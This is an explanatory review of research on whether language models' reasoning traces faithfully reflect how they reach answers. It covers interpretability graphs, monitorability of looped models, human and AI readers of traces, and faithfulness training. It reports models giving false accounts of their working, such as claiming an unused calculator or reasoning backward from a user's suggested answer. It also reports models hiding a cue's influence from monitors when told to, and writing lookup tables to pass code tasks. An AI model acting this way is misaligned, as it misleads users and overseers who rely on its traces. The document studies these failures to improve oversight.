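When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but neither route involves carrying, and the explanation leaves out the estimate.

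Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add in whatever way produced good predictions.

Some causal evidence for the last-digit route comes from a different task, in which the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It used the same "6 plus 9" feature to work out the year, in effect adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

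The model explained its addition only after answering, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. In the second case, the misleading text came before the answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then gave 0.8 as the cosine, and 0.8 times 5 is 4. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.) According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it would multiply by next. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working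 to reach the new one. With a square root that the model could calculate, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer.

A reader of this trace would think that the 0.8 led to the 4, when the model had worked backward from the 4. Editing the trace might not reveal this, because changing 0.8 to 0.6 could well change the final answer, which would make the step look like a genuine part of the reasoning. Changing the user's suggestion reveals its influence without access to activations, but the graph also shows how the suggestion got into the working.

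These cases show that such things happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, and an auditor often doesn't. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it cannot explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

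### Concepts shared by a trace and a direct answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested large numbers of internal concepts in five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions once directly and once after writing a reasoning trace, and the researchers kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many separate features, to list the concepts that were active in each run when the model answered.

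They then removed the concepts that the two runs had in common from the direct run, and measured how much less likely the answer became:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $\mathbf{r}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{r}'$ is the same activation without the shared concepts. Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the strongest concepts. Removing random concepts had almost no effect, so damage to the activation alone does not explain the drop.

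The overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of this drop. Among the cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median drop, compared with the 50% expected if overlap and drop were unrelated. A researcher who finds that the activations behind a trace resemble those behind a direct answer therefore learns very little about what drives the answer.

Some of the concepts that mattered did not appear in the trace, but such omissions can be harmless. On a question about Chinese folk art, for instance, the shared concepts in Gemma 2 9B included one for translation from Chinese to English, which nobody would expect to see there.

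A large $\Delta p$, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of a faithful trace, can occur even when the trace omits a cause of the decision. If the concept of Miguel Garcia's religion was active in both runs and pushed both towards rejection, removing it would make rejection much less likely. $\Delta p$ would then be large even if the trace discussed only his debts. The measure shows that the answers with and without a trace depend on the same internal concepts, but somebody still has to check whether the trace mentions them.

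### Models that loop before they write

All of these methods need access to a model's internals. Outside researchers therefore work mostly on open models, many of them small or outdated, and only the developers can run the same tests on the leading commercial systems. This problem became more pressing in September 2026, when *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) described reports that OpenAI had built part of Astra as a looped model, a design also called recurrent depth.

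A looped model sends its activations through some of its layers several times before it puts out each token. With $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers used once and $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers used $T$ times, the effective depth is

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives an effective depth of 44. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, which gives an effective depth of 192.

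Looping weakens one reason for expecting hard reasoning to appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues relied on the fact that a result from a late layer must become a token to get back to an early layer. In a looped model, it can return as an activation that nobody can read. If every step of a problem needed one layer, a model with 22 layers could do at most 22 dependent steps between tokens, and a second pass would allow 44. A chain of 60 steps would still have to leave something in the text. The number of passes therefore limits how much work looping can move out of the trace.

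A looped model can write a trace like any other model, so Kahn is wrong to say, as a general description, that its only natural language output is the final answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that reusing layers adds computation before each token, just as having more ordinary layers would. He thinks it very likely that Astra uses looping, though OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, the hidden chain of computation behind each token is at most about twice as long as in GPT-4. Several safety experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

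The most direct measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who ran two looped Ouro models with four, six and eight passes on the same questions and compared their corrected disclosure scores. When the prompt told the model to hide a cue's influence, more passes lowered the scores on three of eight tasks. In the smaller model, going from four passes to eight reduced the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks did not decline consistently.

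The traces did not get systematically shorter, and the models still solved about as many problems. With more passes, the models more often described the cue as a check on their own working, or did not mention it. But these are tiny models, four passes is their default, and the scores are noisy.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige with six models that do not loop. With no instruction to hide anything, Nanbeige averaged 81.35%, while the others averaged between 67.18% and 76.92%. This makes it unlikely that looping by itself ruins a trace, but it doesn't show that looping helps, because the models also differ in training and in many other ways.

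In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI says this finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

Astra can also complete tasks of some length without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the tasks it completes half the time this way would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the available tasks were too short to measure this well, and the full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end might be enough for a simple loan application, in which case the model would have little need to write down what drove its decision.

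None of this shows that looping is the cause. Pachocki attributes the decline in monitorability to reasons that do not depend on the architecture. Raschka notes that more capable models tend to write less anyway. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance. Separating these explanations would require comparing Astra with a version that had the same training but no loops, which only OpenAI could do.

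## What human readers and AI judges can tell from a trace

Most people who rely on a trace cannot rerun the model hundreds of times or record its activations, so they can only read what it wrote. To test whether careful reading is enough, researchers must measure which steps mattered without relying on their wording, then compare readers' judgments with those measurements.

### How much one step changes the odds

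In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) built such a key for mathematics problems. They define a step's importance as the change it makes in the chance that the model reaches the final answer it went on to give. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus the trace so far, $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer from there, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance once the model has also written step $a$. They estimated each chance by letting the model finish the trace 50 times and counting how often it reached the answer. An advantage has a sign, unlike the divergence that Macar and colleagues used, so it shows whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it.

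One trace for a competition geometry problem contains two similar expressions of doubt. At step 220, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again, but the chance that it would reach its final answer did not change. At step 305, it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" and found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

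Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 50%, the estimate will often be off by 7 percentage points or more, and over a trace with hundreds of steps it will make many accidental jumps. Du and colleagues therefore pooled the estimates from neighbouring steps and looked for points where the chance changed and stayed changed. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. When they picked steps using half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of them held up on the other half.

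Such steps are rare. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, about 2% of steps qualified, and about 0.5% when the model used its reasoning mode.

### Can another model find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues then gave four open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the problem, the correct answer and the whole response, and asked these judges to rate each step's advantage from the text. The score for their rankings is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over strict and loose cut-offs. A random ranking scores about 0.02, and the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065.

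A perfect score is impossible because the labels are noisy. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score by using half of the continuations to predict the labels that came from the other half, which gave a score of about 0.6. This is about nine times the best judge's score.

Training helped. The researchers turned the same four models into critics by training them on the measured chances, then tested them on held-out responses from the same five benchmarks:

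| | Final answer wrong | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for that score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for that share | about 61% | 72% |

The critics' most confident picks were nearly as accurate as they could be given the noise when the final answer was wrong, but most were mistaken when the answer was correct.

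The gap may exist partly because the small model often seemed to invent its wrong answer in the last line, so a critic could do well just by flagging the line that states the answer. Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. When the researchers measured the chance of reaching the *correct* answer instead, scores fell overall, and relative to a random ranking the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones. The two measures are the same for a correct response, so the change in results probably comes from the wrong responses. Apparently a critic can often identify the line that settled on a particular wrong answer, but not the line that led the model away from the right one.

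A stronger model might recover more from the text, since the untrained judges improved with size and none of the leading commercial models were tested. But the critic with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well on the familiar benchmarks as the one with 27 billion. If the text contained most of the missing information, the larger critic should have recovered more of it.

### Predictable steps and a cue from an expert

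A step can matter a good deal and still have an advantage near zero, because the model was almost certain to write it. Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time and then reaches its answer 94% of the time, but reaches it only 44% of the time if it writes something else. Before the step, the chance is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 44%, or 89%. The advantage is 5 points, although the step beats the alternatives by 50. Du and colleagues prove the general relation, in which $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the model writes step $a$:

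$$Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \neq a}[Q(s,a')] = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}$$

They did not measure the left-hand side, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as different.

This limits one of their conclusions. With reasoning mode on, the share of responses whose chance of ending correctly was above 50% at every step, including the first, rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", but a high chance of success at the start could also mean that the model reliably solves them while writing the response. Before writing anything, a person who reliably does long multiplication on paper also has a high chance of getting the right answer, even though they still need to work it out on paper.

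The same caution applies to their test with a planted cue. They took 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the community had clearly judged the poster to be in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, in reasoning mode, judged each post once unchanged and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The cue raised agreement with the expert from 37% to 95% and reduced the share of responses containing at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%.

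The drop also appeared in the 37 cases where the model had agreed with the expert anyway, so it was not just a side effect of changed answers. In one example with the cue, the model weighs the author's joke, the friend's advice and the other person's tears, and near the end cites the expert's opinion as a reason, so the trace would pass a disclosure test. But the model's answer had been almost certain from the first step, and the apparent deliberation that followed never put it in doubt. The model may still have needed some of that text to reach its answer, but the experiment shows that the cue had largely settled what that answer would be.

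### People picking the step that mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) gave people a similar task. The researchers took traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four the target depended on. Each person answered 50 such questions, with bonuses for high scores.

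Readers averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing. None reached 50%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same option, but that option was right on only 40% of those questions.

The questions are odd, so these figures may be less damning than they look. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model starts on a different thought ("So first, maybe I should find ..."). The earlier sentence that restates the length of a sprint is an obvious choice, but deleting it makes no difference because the length is also in the problem.

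So the test measures what prompted the model to write a sentence at that moment, while many readers were probably looking for where the sentence's content came from. Their mistake was reasonable, and it is weak evidence about whether they could find the steps that decided the final answer. The test does show that the order of ideas in a trace can depend on phrases a reader would skip as filler.

Readers also did much better on R1's traces, scoring 37.8%, than on Qwen's, where they scored 20.9%, which is worse than guessing. Readers therefore got at least some usable information from R1's traces, although Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal.

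### Finding errors and judging answers

Readers are better at finding mistakes that are visible in the text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, including a plain step-by-step trace, a plan followed by its execution, and a chain of smaller subproblems. They planted one error in some traces and recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes.

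When a plain trace contained an error, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time, and they raised false alarms on 7.7% of the plain traces without errors. The format with a plan was the most popular, but people located only 57.1% of its errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of its error-free traces. The subproblem format got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, but it had the highest false alarm rate, at 20.8%.

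The samples are very small. Each person judged each format for errors only once, and the false-alarm rates for plain traces and subproblems are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 cases and 5 in 24. People also saw all six versions of the same problem, so they could compare a faulty version with sound ones, which a normal user cannot do.

Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement between readers ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If readers cannot agree on the key step, most of them cannot be right about it.

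People often read a trace to decide whether to accept an answer they cannot check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, simulated this with high-school graduates and difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while those who also saw the traces accepted 64.5%.

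The paper concludes that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Its own figures suggest something milder. Because half of the answers were wrong, the acceptance rate for wrong answers follows from the reported accuracy:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% |
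| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% |

The trace made people much more willing to accept correct answers and barely changed how they treated wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, a difference of 2 points could easily be chance, and one of 15 points is suggestive. Only the arguments for and against seem to have helped people reject wrong answers. DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have described how R1 reached its answer. They were still useful, much like the imaginary highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

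### Missing steps

Omissions are the most important flaw in a trace when the goal is to find what caused a decision. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on several types of flawed reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest to detect. People's trust mostly followed whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who agreed found fewer errors.

AI judges have the same weakness. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and in one test they replaced a step with an illogical one. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini recognised the fault 83% to 95% of the time when shown that step and the ones before it. When given the whole solution, they named the exact step only 56% to 68% of the time, and they also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions.

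In another test, the researchers deleted steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, the average rating stayed around 3. These judges are no longer current, and GPT-4.1 itself supplied the reference ratings, so the size of the error is uncertain. But these omissions were relatively easy to detect, because deleting a step from a derivation leaves two lines that do not connect. An explanation of a loan decision can omit the applicant's religion without leaving a visible gap.

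Mittal and Arike's first test checks whether each step follows logically from the steps before it. They call this "causality", but it is soundness in the terms used here.

### Grading every step

Grading each step for soundness does find problems that a score for final answers misses. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, collected 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining facts. Three AI graders gave each step 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong, and the majority decided. A trace's score is the average over its $n$ steps:

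$$\text{RIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Advani counts a trace as flawed if this score is below 0.8. By that standard, 50% of Mistral 7B's correct answers had flawed traces, as did 55% of Llama 3 8B's and 69% of Qwen 2.5 7B's.

A short trace can fall below the cut-off with fewer wrong steps than a long one. One wrong step in four gives a score of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but two wrong steps in ten give 0.80, which is high enough to pass. The graders agreed with one another reasonably well, but Advani reports no comparison with human graders. The rates were also measured on small models. The Putnam test by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, which looked for a narrower kind of fault, found rates of 1% to 19% in much stronger models.

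In Advani's opening example, a model is asked for 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply by 0.2, gives 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16. This error is a clue to what produced the answer, because correct arithmetic on the written numbers could not have given 12. The model may have got it some other way.

A correct step doesn't show whether the model relied on it. If the model had written 80 × 0.15 = 12, a grader would have given the step full marks whether the model used it to reach the answer or already knew the answer.

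Advani also trained a small classifier to predict from a trace's text whether the trace would count as flawed. It scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A program can learn to grade soundness this way because soundness is a property of the text. The critics that Du and colleagues trained also had the text, but when the answer was correct, they could hardly find the steps that had mattered.

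### How much research depends on reading traces

The survey of 1,000 papers by Barez and colleagues gives an idea of how often researchers rely on such readings. GPT-4o sorted the papers by which of their claims would fail if traces did not reflect the model's computation.

In 21.7% of papers, a central claim depended on the traces. In 18.6%, the claim was part of the method, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its traces, and in 3.1% it was an argument about safety or deployment. Another 15.2% showed traces to people as explanations but did not rely on them for anything else. A central claim depended on the traces in 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The overall share of such papers did not decline over the period.

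The total may be too high. In one check, the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For 10 of them, GPT-4o had chosen one of the top two categories and the human annotator had not. GPT-4o would be expected to put about 22 papers from a random sample of 100 in those categories, so nearly half of those labels may be wrong. The true share could then be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers that belonged there. Most of the disputed papers used traces as part of a method, for instance by rewarding or pruning steps, without claiming that the traces explain the model. Such a method can improve accuracy even if the traces are not faithful.

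## Tests that measure influence and prediction

Besides accuracy and readability, an evaluation should report how much each suspected factor changes the model's answers, how often the traces cite that factor, and how much of its influence passes through the trace. It can also report simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's answers to related inputs. Evaluators can score simulatability without knowing the true cause of an answer, because they only need to compare the observer's predictions with the model's answers.

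### How much an explanation helps an observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn simulatability into a score. An observer sees a case and the model's answer to it, and predicts the model's answer to a similar case. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the two accuracies, the Normalised Simulatability Gain is

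$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the observer makes 14 errors per 100 predictions instead of 20. The gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, which means 30% fewer errors. This is a net figure, so the explanation may have corrected six predictions and made none wrong, or corrected twelve and made six wrong.

Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. The cases in each pair usually differed in only one or two features, such as a patient's age. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave yes-or-no answers with explanations, and five models acted as observers.

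Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% was impossible because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every case would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

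For roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The models answered each case only once, so this reversal could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

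An explanation can help with prediction without containing any information specific to the model that wrote it. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with a model's own explanation and 31.7% with one from another family.

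This is evidence that the explanations contain some information about the particular model. But in all five families, the borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the help came from reasons that another model might have given. Mayne and colleagues also conclude that the extra information cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but their test doesn't show this, because the model that supplied the borrowed explanation had not studied the other model's decisions. If an outsider had seen thousands of those decisions, its explanations might have helped as much as the model's own.

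Hong and Roth (2026) got a similar result in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini had to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. When it read Llama 3 8B's trace, its predictions improved by 24.0 points for Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Fluent writing did not make explanations more useful. A template that quoted the most influential sentence of the passage improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but when a language model worked the selected evidence into smoother prose, they improved by only about 2 points.

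### When people make the predictions

People seem to gain much less from a model's explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and a normalised gain of 5%. An accuracy gain this small could well be due to chance, and some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time.

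The volunteers' comments suggest that they did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. A vivid detail could mislead them. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and drew the wrong conclusion about how GPT-4 would judge the danger of being a police officer.

In the same study, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Before seeing any explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, probably because it often declined to guess. Part of its improvement may therefore be a greater willingness to answer. On the questions that volunteers also answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as the volunteer only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would agree 50% of the time. A large gain for AI judges is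 therefore weak evidence that a bank's staff would benefit.

### What a monitor can infer from a trace

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues study whether a monitor can work out from a trace what influenced the model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes two of their test types. An intervention test is much like a planted-cue test, except that the monitor has to infer how the change in the input affected the model's reasoning. In an outcome-property test, the researcher knows in advance that the output will have a certain property, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used it.

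The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If religion influences only 5% of a model's loan decisions, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time but scores zero because it catches nothing. A monitor that always raises an alarm also scores zero because it clears nothing.

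This score can give credit to a trace that never mentions the factor, if the monitor can infer the factor's influence from something else, such as a missing derivation. It also penalises traces that suggest an influence where there was none, which a disclosure rate does not count. But the score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a bank that switched to a better monitor could get a higher score from the same traces.

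### Training on predictions

Developers can train models on these scores as well as measure them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write traces from which another model could predict what would happen without a planted cue. The procedure for each question had four steps:

1. Run the model with the cue and without it.
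2. Show a second model the question with the cue, the trace and the answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, tell the first model to rewrite its trace, up to ten times, until the prediction is right.
4. Train the model towards the traces that worked and away from those that failed.

The training does not try to stop the model from following cues. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her. In its trace, it repeated her opinion but gave only other reasons for its answer. (Hase and Potts write that the trace did not mention her opinion, but the example they print shows that it did.) After training, the model first argued in its trace that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match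 her view.

Their score is the square root of the product that Guan and colleagues use. On a set of logic questions, sensitivity rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms on less than 3% of the other answers. If the false alarm rate was 3% both before and after, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.92. The low false alarm rate matters because a model that had merely learned to attribute its answers to every cue it saw would have a high one.

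The models learned a fairly narrow skill. Their scores improved by 35 points on planted cues but by only 2 points on pairs of ordinary related questions. On two of the four sets of ordinary questions, the improvement came from answers that had become easier to predict without the trace. Training on one type of pair did not help with the other. Qwen3-235B also improved less on cues against an option, from 53% to 57%, than on cues for an option, from 34% to 72%.

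*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used much more varied material. Its program looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the program renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

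They then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to every question about whether a user's stated opinion had changed its moral verdict. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of the cases where it hadn't. The training included no questions of this type. When asked about cues planted in academic questions, however, it still answered yes in 53% of the cases where the cue had made no difference.

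The trained model was no better at predicting itself than a different model trained on the same data about it. This suggests that it had learned about its behaviour from the examples, as an outsider could, and not by examining its own computation. Mayne and colleagues had found an advantage for a model's own explanations, but the models they compared had not been trained on such data. Karvonen and colleagues note that another group found an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test, and they are unsure why.

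When models were trained to write free explanations instead of answering yes or no, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The explanations contained specific, confident claims about which edits would matter, and many were wrong.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such methods are special cases of training for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. They would add a term that scores related answers together:

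$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are consistent and −1 if they are not. When there is a reasoning trace, the answers count as consistent if the trace explains any difference between them.

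A model can satisfy $\phi$ without being useful. For example, a loan model that rejects everybody treats all religions alike, and its traces have no differences to explain. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they want developers to keep the ordinary objective. Their paper is a proposal, so it is not evidence that general consistency training would make traces more faithful.

### Scores for the flow of information

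All of these tests need somebody to choose an edit or a cue. Jia and colleagues wanted scores that work on any task, so they found ways to estimate sufficiency, completeness and necessity from ordinary responses. For sufficiency, a separate model reads only the trace, and they measure how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token of the text. If $g_t$ is the sensitivity to token $t$, the trace's share is

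$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

where $C$ is the trace and the lower sum covers the prompt, the trace and the answer. If the sensitivities add up to 50 for the prompt, 30 for the trace and 20 for the answer, the trace's share is 0.3. The prompt's share, here 0.5, serves as a measure of the direct path. They also tried a blunter method for necessity, in which they hid the trace from the model as it answered and measured how much the answer changed.

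One check of the scores compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's traces disclosed the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The uncertainty score and the sensitivity scores ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the method of hiding the trace ranked it as less faithful.

This is a weak test, since a score unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time. It also compares every score with disclosure, which is a different property from necessity. A model may disclose a hint in its trace even if it could follow the hint without the trace, so the reversed ranking isn't necessarily an error.

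The training results are more convincing. Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed which parts of the text could shape the model during training. In the most successful version, only the trace's tokens contributed directly to the update. In the code-repair experiment, the models still wrote lookup tables, but with three of the four methods the traces revealed this much more often.

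They also used that version to train a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints. When they later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as a conventionally trained model did. But the hint's influence was at least implicitly visible in about 90% of the traces that followed it, while the conventional model's traces became less revealing as training continued. Both models were equally accurate without hints. The method therefore made a shortcut that was absent from training easier to see, but did not make the model less likely to use it.

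### Why the scores disagree

Different formulas for measuring the same change tend to agree. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares three measures of how far an answer shifts after an intervention and finds correlations of at least 0.67 between them. Scores based on different tests agree much less. Wang and colleagues computed a score by removing shared concepts from a model's activations. Its correlation was only about 0.10 with tests that edit the text of a trace, and 0.25 and 0.30 with two measures based on the model's internals. The comparison used one small model and one set of logic questions, so these figures are rough.

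We should expect low correlations if the tests measure different properties. Suppose a loan model decides based on religion before it writes anything, then states this in its trace. It would get a perfect disclosure score and a necessity score near zero. If religion instead influenced what the model wrote about debt, and the model decided from those remarks without mentioning religion, it would get a low disclosure score and a high necessity score.

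The results also depend heavily on the choice of pairs. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Hong and Roth's two studies differed on which explanations were most useful. In the first, which used follow-up questions on general knowledge, explanations written after the answer helped AI judges as much as reasoning traces did. In the second, which used questions about a shared passage, traces improved predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards improved them by only 3 to 4. The traces in the second study sometimes noted that the passage did not contain an answer, which helped in predicting a model that could reply "not available".

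A single score can therefore look good because of the choice of pairs or observer. An evaluation is more informative if it fixes those choices in advance and reports several scores on the same cases.

### A protocol for the loan model

Suppose a bank wants to know whether the sentence about religion affects its loan model's decisions, as it apparently did for Miguel Garcia. All the results below are invented.

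The bank compares the model's decisions to approve or reject when a sentence gives a minority religion and when it gives a majority religion. The bank tests the model version and full prompt it actually uses, because Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company description could bring a bias back. If the bank doesn't know which factors to suspect, an automated search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues can propose some.

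The bank makes pairs by copying 1,000 applications and changing only that sentence in each copy, and people check a sample of the edits. It also makes two sets of control pairs, one that rewords an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the decision, and one that moves the debt ratio across the bank's limit, which should.

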